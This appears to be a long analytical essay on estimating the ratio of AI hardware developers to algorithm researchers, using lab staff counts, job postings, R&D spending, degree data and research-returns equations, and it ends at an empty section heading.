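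Epoch AI takes its records from company statements and press reports, and looks for counts of full-time, permanent staff. It warns that its figure for a company like OpenAI is not directly comparable with its figure for Google. It counts everyone at OpenAI, including sales, legal and office staff, but only the main AI division at Google, Google DeepMind, because most of Google does other things. The DeepMind figure therefore leaves out the Google salespeople who sell the Gemini models.

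Suppose two labs each have 1,000 researchers and 3,000 supporting staff in sales and administration. The first is an independent company, so its staff count is 4,000. The second is a division whose parent company employs the support staff, so its count is 1,000. Dividing researchers by staff would make the second lab look four times as devoted to research, although both do the same work with the same number of people. The error can also go the other way, because some AI researchers at a large company work outside its AI division.

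Outsourcing distorts the totals further. In March 2026, xAI was advertising 27 jobs producing and labelling data, work that other labs mostly buy from contractors.

Staff counts also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI notes that labs' staff figures appear only sporadically and that a newly reported number may be months old. When it calculates revenue per employee, it assumes that staff numbers have kept growing at the average rate of the previous six months.

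Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI plans to grow from roughly 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026, and that this would mean hiring about 12 people a day. At that rate, 3,500 hires would take about 290 days, so the 4,500 figure probably dates from about March 2026.

Anthropic's staff total can be worked out from its finances. Its share prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), has a filing date of 26 October. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, the company earned $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up 1,206 percent on a year earlier, and $6.6 million per employee over the last 12 months. The rise implies about $2.5 billion for the first nine months of 2025. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* gives $4.59 billion for the whole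 of 2025, which leaves about $2.1 billion for its last quarter. Assuming the 12 months ended in September:

($33 billion + $2.1 billion) ÷ $6.6 million = about 5,300 employees

If Anthropic calculated revenue per employee using its average staff over the year, it had more than 5,300 employees by the end of the year. The same calculation for the previous year, when revenue per employee was $1.4 million, gives roughly 2,000. A forecaster using a year-old count would underestimate Anthropic's staff by a factor of more than two.

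### What job postings add

Labs don't publish how many of their staff do research, so forecasters look at the labs' job postings. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) categorized the jobs that leading labs were advertising in early March 2026. Research made up 12 percent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. Sales and related work was the largest category at both companies, with 31 percent of open roles at Anthropic and 28 percent at OpenAI.

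OpenAI also had 21 openings for developing its own chips, or 3 percent of its postings. That implies about 700 postings in total, of which around 50 were for research, so OpenAI was advertising nearly half as many chip jobs as research jobs. People hired for chip jobs count as hardware workers. Anthropic, which was not developing its own chips at the time, had no chip openings.

Vacancies show whom a company wants to add, and its existing staff may have a very different mix of jobs. Multiplying OpenAI's 4,500 staff by the 7 percent of vacancies that are for researchers gives 315, which could therefore be far from the actual number. For example, a lab with 1,000 employees, 400 of them researchers, might hire another 1,000 people, 7 percent of them researchers. It would then have 470 researchers among 2,000 staff, or 23.5 percent, more than three times their share of the vacancies.

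Over the year to March 2026, the sales share of open roles rose from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI and from 17 to 31 percent at Anthropic. Staff who joined earlier were hired when a smaller share of hiring was for sales, so research probably makes up a larger share of staff than of vacancies at both companies.

The number of postings is also a poor guide to the number of hires. Denain and Hutcheson point out that one "Research Engineer" listing might lead to one hire, ten hires or none, and that a team with 20 openings could be large and growing or might not exist yet. Jobs with high turnover are advertised more often than jobs people keep for years. Labs may also recruit well-known researchers without advertising.

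Counting job postings on a single day can also mislead. The newsletter *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, written over a holiday, covers OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind together, yet its total is about what Denain and Hutcheson's figures imply for OpenAI alone. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* now lists a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings, last updated on 25 November 2026. A forecaster could use it to average the research share over many months and to see how long each posting stays up, but it wouldn't show how many people the labs hired through each posting.

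### From OpenAI's staff to its algorithm researchers

The number of algorithm researchers is easiest to estimate for OpenAI, because its staff total and job postings both date from around March 2026. The calculation requires the share of staff who work in research and the share of those researchers who mainly develop new methods.

For the first fraction, 7 percent is a sensible low value, since the research share of staff is probably higher than the research share of vacancies. The high value has to be an assumption. If half the staff joined when 50 percent of hires were researchers, and the other half when 7 percent were, researchers would make up 28.5 percent of the company, which the table rounds to 30 percent.

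The second fraction is needed because research departments also employ people who run evaluations, prepare data and maintain the software for experiments. The low value of 50 percent is a guess, and the high value of 100 percent would mean that everyone in research is an algorithm researcher.

| OpenAI, about March 2026 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Share in research | 7 percent | 30 percent (assumed) |
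| Research staff | 315 | 1,350 |
| Share mainly developing new methods | 50 percent (assumed) | 100 percent (assumed) |
| Algorithm researchers | about 160 | 1,350 |

The high figure is more than eight times the low one. If a single number is needed, the best choice is their geometric mean, about 460, because it is as many times larger than the low figure as it is smaller than the high one. Estimating the range the same way for Anthropic, with its 12 percent research share, gives about 320 to 1,590 algorithm researchers. That range is less reliable because it combines a staff total from autumn 2026 with postings from March.

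The estimate depends much more on the assumed research share than on OpenAI's exact staff total. The assumed share alone changes the answer by a factor of more than four, whereas a staff total of 5,000 instead of 4,500 would raise both ends of the range by only 11 percent. A forecaster should try to improve the estimate of the research share first.

### What makes the range wider

Job titles are a weak guide to who develops new methods. One OpenAI "Research Engineer" posting was for running AI models on a portable consumer device, which is closer to product development. Anthropic was hiring for teams that build training environments, which are simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error. Some of that work is routine production, and some creates new ways of training. AI safety researchers are similarly hard to classify, and they belong in the count if their main work is developing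 new methods.

Secrecy prevents outsiders from settling these cases, but the author lists in the technical reports that labs publish with new models offer a partial check. A forecaster can collect the names from a lab's reports over a year, remove duplicates and compare the total with the estimated range. If a lab credited only 100 people on its research, for example, an estimate of 1,350 would need explaining. But a list may include everyone who worked on the model, including engineers and product staff, and may omit researchers whose methods the lab hasn't used yet or wants to keep secret. The check is most useful when the report groups contributors by the work they did.

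Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) examined six firms in June 2026 for *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*. Two of the groups covered, Seed and Qwen, are research teams inside ByteDance and Alibaba, which may handle sales for them. DeepSeek had 47 postings, only one of them in sales. Research shares based on these postings would look high next to OpenAI's, for the same reason that Google DeepMind's would. Staff totals are also harder to find for Chinese labs, and Epoch AI's company database doesn't yet cover Alibaba because there is too little data.

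Chinese labs also hire people with less experience. Wu and colleagues found that technical job postings at Chinese labs required 1.6 years of previous work on average, compared with 5.5 years at American labs. This weakens the assumption that one researcher at a Chinese lab represents the same amount of research labour as one at an American lab, though it doesn't change a head count.

Some Chinese algorithm researchers work at companies that no list of AI labs would include. Meituan, best known for food delivery, has developed a language model with 560 billion parameters. A worldwide total therefore needs a separate estimate for China, with a wide range. As a crude starting point, Stanford HAI counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 30 from China. If each model took a similar number of researchers in both countries, China would add 60 percent to the American total. The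 true addition would be lower if Chinese labs have smaller research teams, and higher if the count misses teams at companies like Meituan.

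## Calculating the ratio and its range

The two counts can produce a spectacular ratio. Dividing the widest hardware figure, Deloitte's two million chip workers, by the narrowest researcher figure, the low estimate of 160 algorithm researchers at OpenAI, gives

2,000,000 ÷ 160 = 12,500

This compares a worldwide industry in 2021 with part of one company in 2026. The ratio is meaningful only if the two sides match in scope and date. This example uses the United States because American figures for about 2025 are available for both sides.

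### Matching the two sides

The first correction is to use the same region for both sides of the ratio. The Semiconductor Industry Association counts more than 338,000 people in the American chip industry, which brings the ratio down to about 2,100 to 1.

That ratio still compares researchers at one company with chip workers at hundreds. Stanford HAI's count of 220,520 American authors and inventors covers every employer. The earlier guess was that 5 to 20 percent of them mainly develop new methods. The geometric mean of that range is 10 percent, or about 22,000 algorithm researchers, which lowers the ratio to 15 to 1.

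Matching the years hardly changes this example. The 338,000 figure is undated, so the 345,000 from the association's 2025 factbook can replace it. A one-year mismatch would matter much more if the example counted researchers at a fast-growing lab such as Anthropic.

Next, the hardware side should include only R&D labour, since all the algorithm researchers do R&D. The association's total covers both manufacturers and design companies, which need different percentages. The narrow official class has about 194,000 manufacturing jobs, which would leave about 151,000 people in design and related work if the two sources used the same boundary. The R&D range for manufacturers was 10 to 39 percent. The range for designers is based on Nvidia, where at most 37 percent of staff design hardware and 74 percent work in R&D of any kind. Applying both ranges gives 75,000 to 187,000 people, or roughly 20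 to 55 percent of the industry. The middle value is a third, or 115,000 people.

The last correction is for AI's share of the workforce. AI chips bring in about half of the industry's worldwide revenue, so 50 percent is a reasonable high value. The low value of 10 percent is a guess, but a much lower one would be hard to reconcile with Nvidia's size, since it may have as many as 14,000 people worldwide designing hardware for AI. The middle value is 22 percent, or about 25,000 people.

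| Step | Hardware workforce | Algorithm researchers | Ratio | Effect of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widest count over narrowest | 2,000,000 | 160 | 12,500 | – |
| Same region | 338,000 | 160 | 2,100 | divides by 6 |
| Researchers at all employers | 338,000 | 22,000 | 15 | divides by 138 |
| Same year | 345,000 | 22,000 | 16 | almost none |
| R&D labour only | 115,000 | 22,000 | 5 | divides by 3 |
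| AI share | 25,000 | 22,000 | 1.1 | divides by 4.5 |

Counting researchers at every employer changes the ratio by far the most. Comparing the chip industry with a few famous labs skips this step, and a more careful count of chip workers won't make up for it. For a forecaster who already has national counts of both groups, the AI share matters most.

If every input takes its middle value, the United States has about as many people developing AI hardware as AI methods. Shulman's figures gave a ratio of 9 to 1 for AI research as a whole, but they included production workers and people working on chips for other uses.

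A ratio meant to cover the labour that supplies compute would add the production workers back, with a lower AI share than the designers. It would work better with worldwide counts than with American ones.

### How wide the range is

Some of the inputs are very uncertain, which the middle values don't show, so each input needs a low and a high value. The 10 percent margin on the industry total is also an assumption. The total may be too high because a trade association has an interest in reporting a large number, or too low because an industry count can miss chip designers at companies such as Amazon.

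| Input | Low | Middle | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American chip workforce | 310,000 | 345,000 | 380,000 | 1.2 |
| Fraction in R&D | 20 percent | 33 percent | 55 percent | 2.8 |
| AI share of that R&D | 10 percent | 22 percent | 50 percent | 5 |
| Algorithm researchers | 11,000 | 22,000 | 44,000 | 4 |

The lowest ratio combines the low hardware values with the high number of researchers:

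310,000 × 0.20 × 0.10 ÷ 44,000 = 0.14

The highest does the opposite:

380,000 × 0.55 × 0.50 ÷ 11,000 = 9.5

The United States could have anywhere from seven algorithm researchers for every AI hardware developer to nearly ten hardware developers for every researcher. The highest estimate of the ratio of hardware developers to researchers is 67 times the lowest. The range is this wide because the uncertainties in the inputs multiply, though no single input is uncertain by more than a factor of five.

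These extremes are a bit pessimistic, because they require every input to be wrong in the most damaging direction. If the errors are independent, some will probably cancel. To allow for this, a forecaster can take the logarithm of each number in the last column, add up the squares of the logarithms, take the square root and convert back. This gives a factor of about 11 instead of 67, and a range from about 0.36 to 3.8.

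The errors probably aren't fully independent, though, because design companies both do a lot of R&D and earn a lot from AI. If they employ more of the American workforce than assumed, both the R&D fraction and the AI share will be too low. The realistic range is somewhere between the two calculations.

The ratio is probably within a factor of ten of one to one, and nobody can say which group is larger. This still rules out ratios in the hundreds or thousands for this definition. Publishing the middle value of 1.1 alone would be misleading, because the decimal place makes it look measured and readers would think the two workforces are equal.

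Knowing the total American chip workforce exactly would narrow the range only slightly, from a factor of 67 to a factor of 55. Knowing the AI share exactly would narrow it more, to a factor of about 13.

The same method gives a similar answer for the whole world. If 10 to 39 percent of the two million chip workers in Deloitte's figure do R&D, and 10 to 50 percent of that work serves AI, there are 20,000 to 390,000 AI hardware developers. The 21 countries in Stanford HAI's data have 26,000 to 105,000 algorithm researchers. Adding China, and crudely assuming it has 60 percent as many as the United States, raises this to between 33,000 and 131,000. The ratio of hardware developers to algorithm researchers is then between 0.15 and 12. This estimate compares different years, since the chip workforce figure is from 2021 and the researcher figures are from 2025.

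### The ratio in money

Companies publish their R&D spending more often than their R&D headcount, so forecasters often compare spending instead. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates how AI automation might affect the economy. The simulation starts in 2025 with one figure for annual spending on improving hardware and another for improving software.

For hardware, the modellers began with five companies' R&D spending in 2022: $17.5 billion at Intel, $5.47 billion at TSMC, $5.3 billion at Nvidia, $5 billion at AMD and $3.4 billion at ASML. They then assumed that about 100 firms do significant hardware R&D and that their spending follows a Zipf distribution, in which the second-largest firm spends half as much as the largest, the third a third as much, and so on:

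$17.5 billion × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) = about $90 billion

They rounded this up to $100 billion and allowed for an error of ten times either way, from $10 billion to $1 trillion.

The assumed distribution fits the listed companies fairly well. It predicts $5.8 billion for the third firm, $4.4 billion for the fourth and $3.5 billion for the fifth. It does worse for the second, predicting $8.75 billion when the second-largest figure on the list is TSMC's $5.47 billion. But the list leaves out Samsung, Broadcom and others, so this is a weak test. Over half of the $90 billion comes from the 95 firms that the modellers didn't look up.

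The guess of 100 firms has little effect on the total, because each additional firm is assumed to spend less than the one before. With 50 firms the total would be about $79 billion, and with 200 it would be about $103 billion. Intel's spending matters much more, since any change in it changes the total by the same percentage. This is a problem for a comparison about AI, because Intel's engineers worked on chips for all kinds of computers and the calculation doesn't separate out the share for AI.

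*GATE* bases its software figure on the number of researchers. It starts from a report that around 20,000 people wrote machine learning papers in 2019, assumes that the number had grown to 50,000, and multiplies by $100,000 of pay each. This gives $5 billion a year, with a range from $1 billion to $25 billion. (One heading gives $10 billion, but the calculation and the table of inputs both use $5 billion.) The hardware figure is therefore 20 times the software figure. At the extremes, the ratio could be as low as 0.4 or as high as 1,000.

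The software figure is probably too low. The Council of Economic Advisers cites an average base salary of $204,000 for AI engineers in June 2024, about twice what the modellers assumed. At that salary, 50,000 researchers would cost about $10 billion, and the ratio would be 10 to 1.

The two figures also cover different kinds of spending. A chip company's R&D budget pays for test wafers and equipment as well as salaries, while the software figure covers only salaries, not the compute used for experiments. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, labour makes up 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing frontier models. If the same held for algorithm research, $5 billion of salaries would imply $10 billion to $17 billion of total spending, and the ratio would be between 6 to 1 and 10 to 1 even without the higher salary.

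Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might automate most work, had estimated all semiconductor R&D at about $70 billion a year in *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), and used about $80 billion for 2022 in his model. His summary for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, gives a figure of under $100 billion. That is close to the figure in *GATE*, as expected, since both cover the same industry in much the same period.

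For software, he estimated that DeepMind spent about $1 billion a year and guessed that the whole field spent 10 to 100 times as much. Elsewhere in the report he narrowed this to between $10 billion and $20 billion. He called the estimates in that part of the report "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

The money comparison depends most on how broadly hardware R&D is defined. Davidson estimated that R&D on AI chips alone came to "maybe a few billion" dollars, based on Nvidia, which spent about $4 billion on all its R&D in 2021 and had roughly 80 percent of the AI chip market. Under the broadest definition he considered, which covers all computing and electronics, R&D came to about $400 billion.

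| Estimate | Hardware R&D a year | Software R&D a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE*, main values | $100 billion | $5 billion | 20 |
| *GATE*, extremes | $10 billion to $1 trillion | $1 billion to $25 billion | 0.4 to 1,000 |
| Davidson, AI chips only | about $4 billion | $10 billion to $20 billion | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Davidson, all semiconductors | $70 billion | $10 billion to $20 billion | 3.5 to 7 |
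| Davidson, computing and electronics | $400 billion | $10 billion to $20 billion | 20 to 40 |

The world was spending several times more on AI software than on AI hardware if hardware includes only work on AI chips, but at least 20 times as much on hardware as on AI software if it includes all of electronics. Davidson argued that the narrow definition is more relevant over a few years, when engineers can adapt existing chip technology to AI, and the broad one over longer periods, when progress may need entirely new kinds of computing. Anyone publishing a ratio should therefore say what period it is meant for.

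The ratio also depends on the date. Davidson estimated that spending on semiconductor R&D was growing by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation and spending on AI software research by about 20 percent. If both rates continued, the ratio of semiconductor to software spending would halve in four to five years.

More recent company figures suggest that hardware and software R&D have both grown. Nvidia had 31,000 R&D staff in January 2026. At $200,000 each, their pay alone would come to $6.2 billion, more than the company's whole R&D budget for 2022. On the software side, Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion, more than the highest value in *GATE* for the world's software R&D. Revenue isn't research spending, but with a single lab earning that much, a figure of $5 billion for the whole field looks out of date.

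These are only rough checks. To update the ratio properly, a forecaster should take the R&D expense from each large chip company's latest annual report and multiply it by that company's own AI share. The labs' research spending should also come from their accounts, including compute for experiments but not compute for serving customers. Without both updates, a forecaster can't tell whether the ratio has gone up or down since 2022.

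### The ratio in degrees

The Council of Economic Advisers compared the hardware and software sides of AI by counting degrees. Its staff reviewed 2,320 fields of study in American education statistics and judged 154 relevant to AI, 103 in hardware and 51 in software. They had no existing classification, so they relied on their own analysis and on advice from people in the industry. Of the AI-relevant degrees that American universities awarded in 2022, 45.2 percent were in hardware fields and 54.8 percent in software fields, a hardware-to-software ratio of about 0.8 to 1.

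The council counted degrees rather than jobs because it wanted to know how many people could work on AI if employers or the government attracted them. A machine learning graduate who works in finance counts fully, since that person could switch. This is a sensible way to measure a talent pool, but it makes the software side very large because it includes every graduate in computer science, most of whom will never invent an AI method, and every graduate in mathematics. In 2022 American universities awarded only 205 doctorates in artificial intelligence, compared with 1,484 in computer science.

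On the hardware side, counting degrees leaves out technicians and operators without one, who account for much of the large head count. The council notes that more than half of semiconductor workers have at least a bachelor's degree, so the missing group could be almost half of the industry. Counting only American degrees also leaves out engineers who trained and work in Taiwan or South Korea.

Head counts give much the same ratio when the software side is equally broad. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita estimated that 519,000 people in the United States build AI systems. Dividing the 345,000 chip workers by that number gives a ratio of 0.7 to 1, without correcting for production labour or AI share. The gap between 0.7 and 16 comes entirely from counting people who invent new methods instead of people who build AI systems.

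The ratio of 1.1 in the worked example is close to parity because both sides are narrowed to developers of AI hardware and AI methods. The degree ratio is close to parity for a different reason, so the resemblance is a coincidence and neither ratio can be used to check the other.

The degree split also depends on some debatable classifications. The council put computer software engineering on the hardware side. It counted computer game programming as directly relevant to AI software, and audio engineering technology and wind energy technology as indirectly relevant to AI hardware. Small fields like these make little difference, but the council also counted mechanical engineering as indirectly relevant to hardware, and that field accounted for 13 percent of the growth in AI-related bachelor's degrees between 2010 and 2022. Only 16 of the 103 hardware fields are directly relevant, compared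 with 24 of the 51 software fields, so a split using only directly relevant fields would probably lean further towards software.

The balance has also been shifting toward software. From 2015 to 2022, bachelor's degrees grew by 8.2 percent a year in the software fields and 2.7 percent in the hardware fields. At those rates, the ratio of hardware to software bachelor's degrees was about 44 percent higher in 2015 than in 2022. If degrees at all levels had followed the same trend, there would have been slightly more hardware degrees than software degrees in 2015.

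### Checking a published ratio

CSET warns that the choice of framework "meaningfully shapes the resulting estimate" of the AI workforce, and a ratio contains two such choices. Someone who comes across a published ratio can check the following:

- **Who counts as a researcher.** "AI researchers" may mean people who invent methods, people who build systems or everyone at a lab. In the American example, replacing inventors with builders changed the ratio from 16 to 0.7.
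- **Whether both sides cover all employers.** If one side is an industry and the other is a handful of companies, the ratio can be more than a hundred times too high.
- **Region and year.** Both should match, and a staff total for a fast-growing lab needs a month as well as a year.
- **Production labour.** It inflates the hardware side of any ratio about inventing things.
- **The AI share.** Check that the author applied one, and whether it rests on revenue, wafers or numbers of chips.
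- **The unit.** Ratios in people, money and degrees aren't interchangeable. For money, check whether both sides include equipment and compute or only salaries.
- **Which inputs are guesses.** A ratio built on one measured number and three assumptions is mostly assumption, however exact the measured number is.
- **The range.** The author should give low and high values for each input and carry them through to the result. If only a single figure appears, a reader can make a rough range by doubling and halving each doubtful input.
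- **Whether the conclusion holds at both ends.** An argument that needs hardware workers to outnumber researchers fails if the range includes ratios below one.

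## Testing what the ratio implies for the pace of progress

The ratio of hardware engineers to algorithm researchers can't by itself show how much each group contributes to AI progress, because it measures labour rather than the progress that labour produces. Two workforces of the same size can improve their technologies at very different speeds, and one workforce can slow down without losing anybody because its remaining problems are harder. A large ratio could therefore mean that most AI progress comes from hardware, or that algorithm researchers are so productive that a few of them keep up with a whole industry.

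### The research equation

Economists link the two with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the ways of fitting it to data:

growth rate of technology = constant × labour^λ × technology^−β

"Technology" is some measure of performance, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the efficiency of an algorithm.

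The exponent λ measures how much a larger workforce raises the growth rate at a given moment. Doubling the workforce doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 percent if λ is 0.5, perhaps because people duplicate each other's work.

The exponent β describes how much harder progress becomes as the technology improves. If β is 1, each doubling of the technology halves the growth rate that the same workforce can achieve. If β is 0.2, each doubling lowers it by 13 percent.

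The returns to research effort are λ/β. To see why, suppose the technology grows at a steady rate. The workforce must then grow just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty:

λ × growth of labour = β × growth of technology

Rearranging gives

λ/β = growth of technology ÷ growth of labour

Returns of 5 mean that each doubling of the workforce goes with five doublings of the technology. A forecaster can estimate returns by dividing the technology's growth rate by the workforce's, without knowing how large the workforce is. Whether the ratio between the hardware and algorithm workforces is 100 to 1 or 1 to 1, returns in either field could take any value.

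### Returns in chip research

The best-known estimate of this kind is in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which uses R&D spending data from 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers around the world. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, growing 35 percent a year, while research effort rose 18-fold. The 18-fold figure also appears in the version published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020.

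Keeping the same pace therefore took 18 times as much research at the end as at the start. The technology improved far more than 18-fold, however, so returns diminished less steeply than the increase in research alone suggests. Assuming that λ is 1, Bloom and colleagues calculate a β of 0.2 for chips, which means returns of 5. For the American economy as a whole, they find a β of 3.4, which means returns of about 0.3.

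Shulman used the same data in his interview with Patel. He said that computing per dollar had improved a million-fold while the labour required had risen 18-fold. In doublings, that is

log₂(1,000,000) ÷ log₂(18) = 19.9 ÷ 4.2 = about 4.8

He concluded that chip technology doubled four to five times for each doubling of labour. He described the output as computing per dollar, but Bloom and colleagues measured transistors per chip. The error makes little difference here, because a doubling every two years for 43 years is 21.5 doublings, and dividing by the 4.2 doublings of labour gives about 5.

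The input matters more for a workforce comparison, because Bloom and colleagues measured "researchers" by spending rather than by head count. They divided R&D spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. A company that spends $1 billion on R&D when that income is $100,000 has 10,000 "effective researchers", even if half the money buys equipment and it employs far fewer people. The 18-fold rise is therefore a rise in real research spending. A forecaster can use it to estimate returns, but can't calculate a ratio between effective researchers and a head count.

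The result also depends on whose spending counts. Bloom and colleagues tried several definitions, and their growth factors give quite different returns:

| Whose R&D counts | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Only the share of each firm's R&D that matches its share of chip patents | 8-fold | 7.2 |
| Baseline | 18-fold | 5.2 |
| All R&D at chip firms, with less weight on conglomerates and memory makers | 26-fold | 4.6 |
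| Intel alone | 347-fold | 2.5 |

The Intel row shows the error in using one famous company's growth to stand for the whole industry's. Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's R&D in 1971, so its effort grew much faster than the industry's. Estimating returns in AI from the staff growth of OpenAI or Anthropic risks the same error.

Chips may have become harder to improve since then. Shulman told Patel that he thought returns were a bit lower as Moore's law neared its end, though growth in research effort had slowed too. Forethought cites estimates of about 7 for computing hardware over a long period and about 5 for graphics processors, the chips most used for AI, from 2006 to 2022. It warns that both may be somewhat too high.

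### Returns in AI software

Shulman also described Tamay Besiroglu's *Are models getting harder to find?*, which applied the Bloom method to AI. By measures such as papers and employment, the workforce behind software advances seemed to double every several years, while algorithmic efficiency doubled faster. Returns would then be above 1, but Shulman gave Patel no precise figure.

Besiroglu later made more careful estimates with Erdil and Ho for five kinds of software. The ranges below and the central value for chess come from *Estimating Idea Production*. The other central values are the ones Forethought reports from the same research.

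| Software | Central estimate of returns | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Solvers for logical conditions | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Stockfish, a chess program | 0.8 | – |

Only the logic solvers have a range entirely above 1. Chess has the best data and the lowest central estimate. None of the five is a language model.

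The data are often too weak to show that research labour had any effect. Erdil and colleagues propose a basic test: a measure of research input should explain progress better than an equation in which λ is zero and labour makes no difference. They report that often no measure passes. A measure does pass for chess, but they still call the evidence weak because they can't rule out that progress attracted more effort, rather than effort producing the progress.

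They also point out that the people counted as input can be defined too narrowly or too broadly. For chess, the count could include only the few people who work on leading programs, or everyone in the world who writes game-playing software. A narrow group in a young field starts small and grows quickly, which makes returns look low. Dividing growth rates, as Bloom and colleagues did for chips, probably overstates returns for chess greatly, so the 5 for chips and the 0.8 for chess aren't fully comparable.

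*GATE* takes returns of 1.25 from this research and combines them with a λ of 0.4 to get a β of 0.32, allowing for roughly a factor of ten of uncertainty in β. However, it uses a λ of 0.14 to calculate the constant in the software equation, which would mean returns of 0.44 with the same β. Anyone who borrows these parameters therefore needs to know which λ their calculation requires.

Forethought's own best guess for AI software is higher, between 1 and 4, because most measurements cover only training efficiency and leave out gains from techniques applied after training and from entirely new capabilities. Forethought lowers the guess to between 0.5 and 2 if the amount of hardware stays fixed, since past researchers had more compute for experiments every year, which may explain some of the progress.

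Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give more recent growth rates in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They list three estimates of how fast AI algorithms improve: 3-fold a year for the first and longest phase of training, and 3.5-fold or 10-fold a year when later improvements are included. Among the inputs to research, total staff at frontier labs has grown 2- to 3-fold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. They recommend measuring growth in research effort as the average growth of its inputs, weighted by how much labs spend on each.

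They cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing models went on researchers' pay. If the rest went on compute, and compute for experiments grew as fast as the chip supply, effort grew by

1/3 × 1.3 doublings + 2/3 × 1.7 doublings = about 1.6 doublings a year

If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, they double 1.6 times a year, and returns are 1.0. At 3.5-fold, returns are 1.1, and at 10-fold they are 2.1. This calculation is rough because it uses total staff instead of researchers and leaves out the compute labs use to run AI systems that help with research, for which Cunningham and colleagues found no data. Like the Intel row, it follows a few fast-growing companies, which pushes the result down.

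Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, use a different equation, which includes compute explicitly:

output = productivity × compute^0.2 × labour^0.8

Labour's exponent of 0.8 is the share of value added that American research organisations spend on payroll. Economic theory implies that this share should equal the exponent if managers combine staff and equipment in the best way. Neither exponent was fitted to AI data. The equation explains why, in the paper's data, AI papers and patents doubled only every ten years while compute doubled about every two. With an exponent of 0.2 on compute, half a doubling of compute a year adds a tenth of a doubling of output.

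The fit is worse for other measures. Scores on machine learning benchmarks doubled every two and a half to three years. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that one reason is their assumption that AI used a constant share of all computing, but Nvidia's revenue rose from the equivalent of 3 percent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022. Their figure of 0.8 shouldn't go into the table of returns because it describes how output responds to labour at one moment, so it is closer to λ than to λ/β.

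Most of these estimates put returns for AI software at around 1 to 2, compared with about 5 for chips. If that is right, algorithms have improved quickly because research effort on them has grown very fast, while chips have improved for decades with a workforce that grew much more slowly.

### What one more worker adds

The research equation can also show where an additional worker would speed up progress more. When a workforce grows by 1 percent, its technology's growth rate rises by about λ percent. One person is 1/L of a workforce of size L, so one more person adds

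λ × g ÷ L

where g is the current growth rate. Dividing the result for algorithms (S, for software) by the result for hardware (H) gives

algorithm researcher ÷ hardware worker = (λS/λH) × (gS/gH) × (LH/LS)

The last term is the workforce ratio. As an illustration, suppose λ is the same on both sides, software improves twice as fast as hardware, and there are 20 hardware workers for every algorithm researcher. One more researcher then adds

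1 × 2 × 20 = 40

times as much as one more hardware worker. With invented numbers, 1,000 researchers might double the efficiency of algorithms every year while 20,000 hardware workers double the efficiency of chips every two years. If λ is 1, ten more researchers would speed up software by 1 percent. It would take 200 more hardware workers to speed up hardware by 1 percent, and hardware started from half the pace.

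The answer is much less certain with current figures. Shulman's 2023 hardware rate was half a doubling a year, while the three software rates from Cunningham and colleagues are 1.6, 1.8 and 3.3 doublings a year. The worldwide ratio of AI hardware developers to algorithm researchers was between 0.15 and 12, with a geometric mean of 1.3.

| | gS/gH | LH/LS | Researcher ÷ hardware worker, equal λ |
|---|---|---|---|
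| Low | 3.2 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Middle | 3.6 | 1.3 | about 5 |
| High | 6.6 | 12 | 80 |

An extra algorithm researcher could contribute between 0.5 and 80 times as much to progress as an extra hardware developer. Most of this range comes from uncertainty in the head counts. The middle value is 5 rather than 40 because the workforce ratio is far below 20 when both groups are counted on a like-for-like basis.

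Algorithmic progress could also be slower than any of these three rates. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and co-authors, who estimate that progress in the first phase of training has been only 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. At those rates, the middle value falls to 1.6 or 3.5.

Using the same λ for software and chips is only a convenient starting point. If λ is 0.4 for software, as in one part of *GATE*, and 1 for chips, as Bloom and colleagues assume, the middle value falls from 5 to 2. With the other λ in *GATE*, 0.14, it falls to 0.7, which means the hardware worker contributes more. These values aren't a sound basis for a conclusion, since Bloom and colleagues chose λ = 1 partly because economists don't agree on a better number. They also considered 0.75. Using 0.75 instead of 1 barely changes the returns for chips, which depend on the quotient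 of λ and β, because the two change together. But it does change the marginal worker's contribution, which depends on λ alone.

The formula also describes only the immediate change in pace and leaves out β, which matters a great deal over a long period. Suppose a country permanently keeps one workforce 1 percent larger than it would have been. Progress speeds up at first, but then the harder problems arrive sooner and the growth rate returns to normal. The technology stays ahead of where it would have been by about λ/β percent, which the estimates above put at around 5 percent for chips and 1 to 2 percent for software. If returns stay at their historical levels, more algorithm researchers can therefore make the bigger difference over the next year or two, while more chip developers make the bigger difference over a generation.

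### Where the assumptions are weakest

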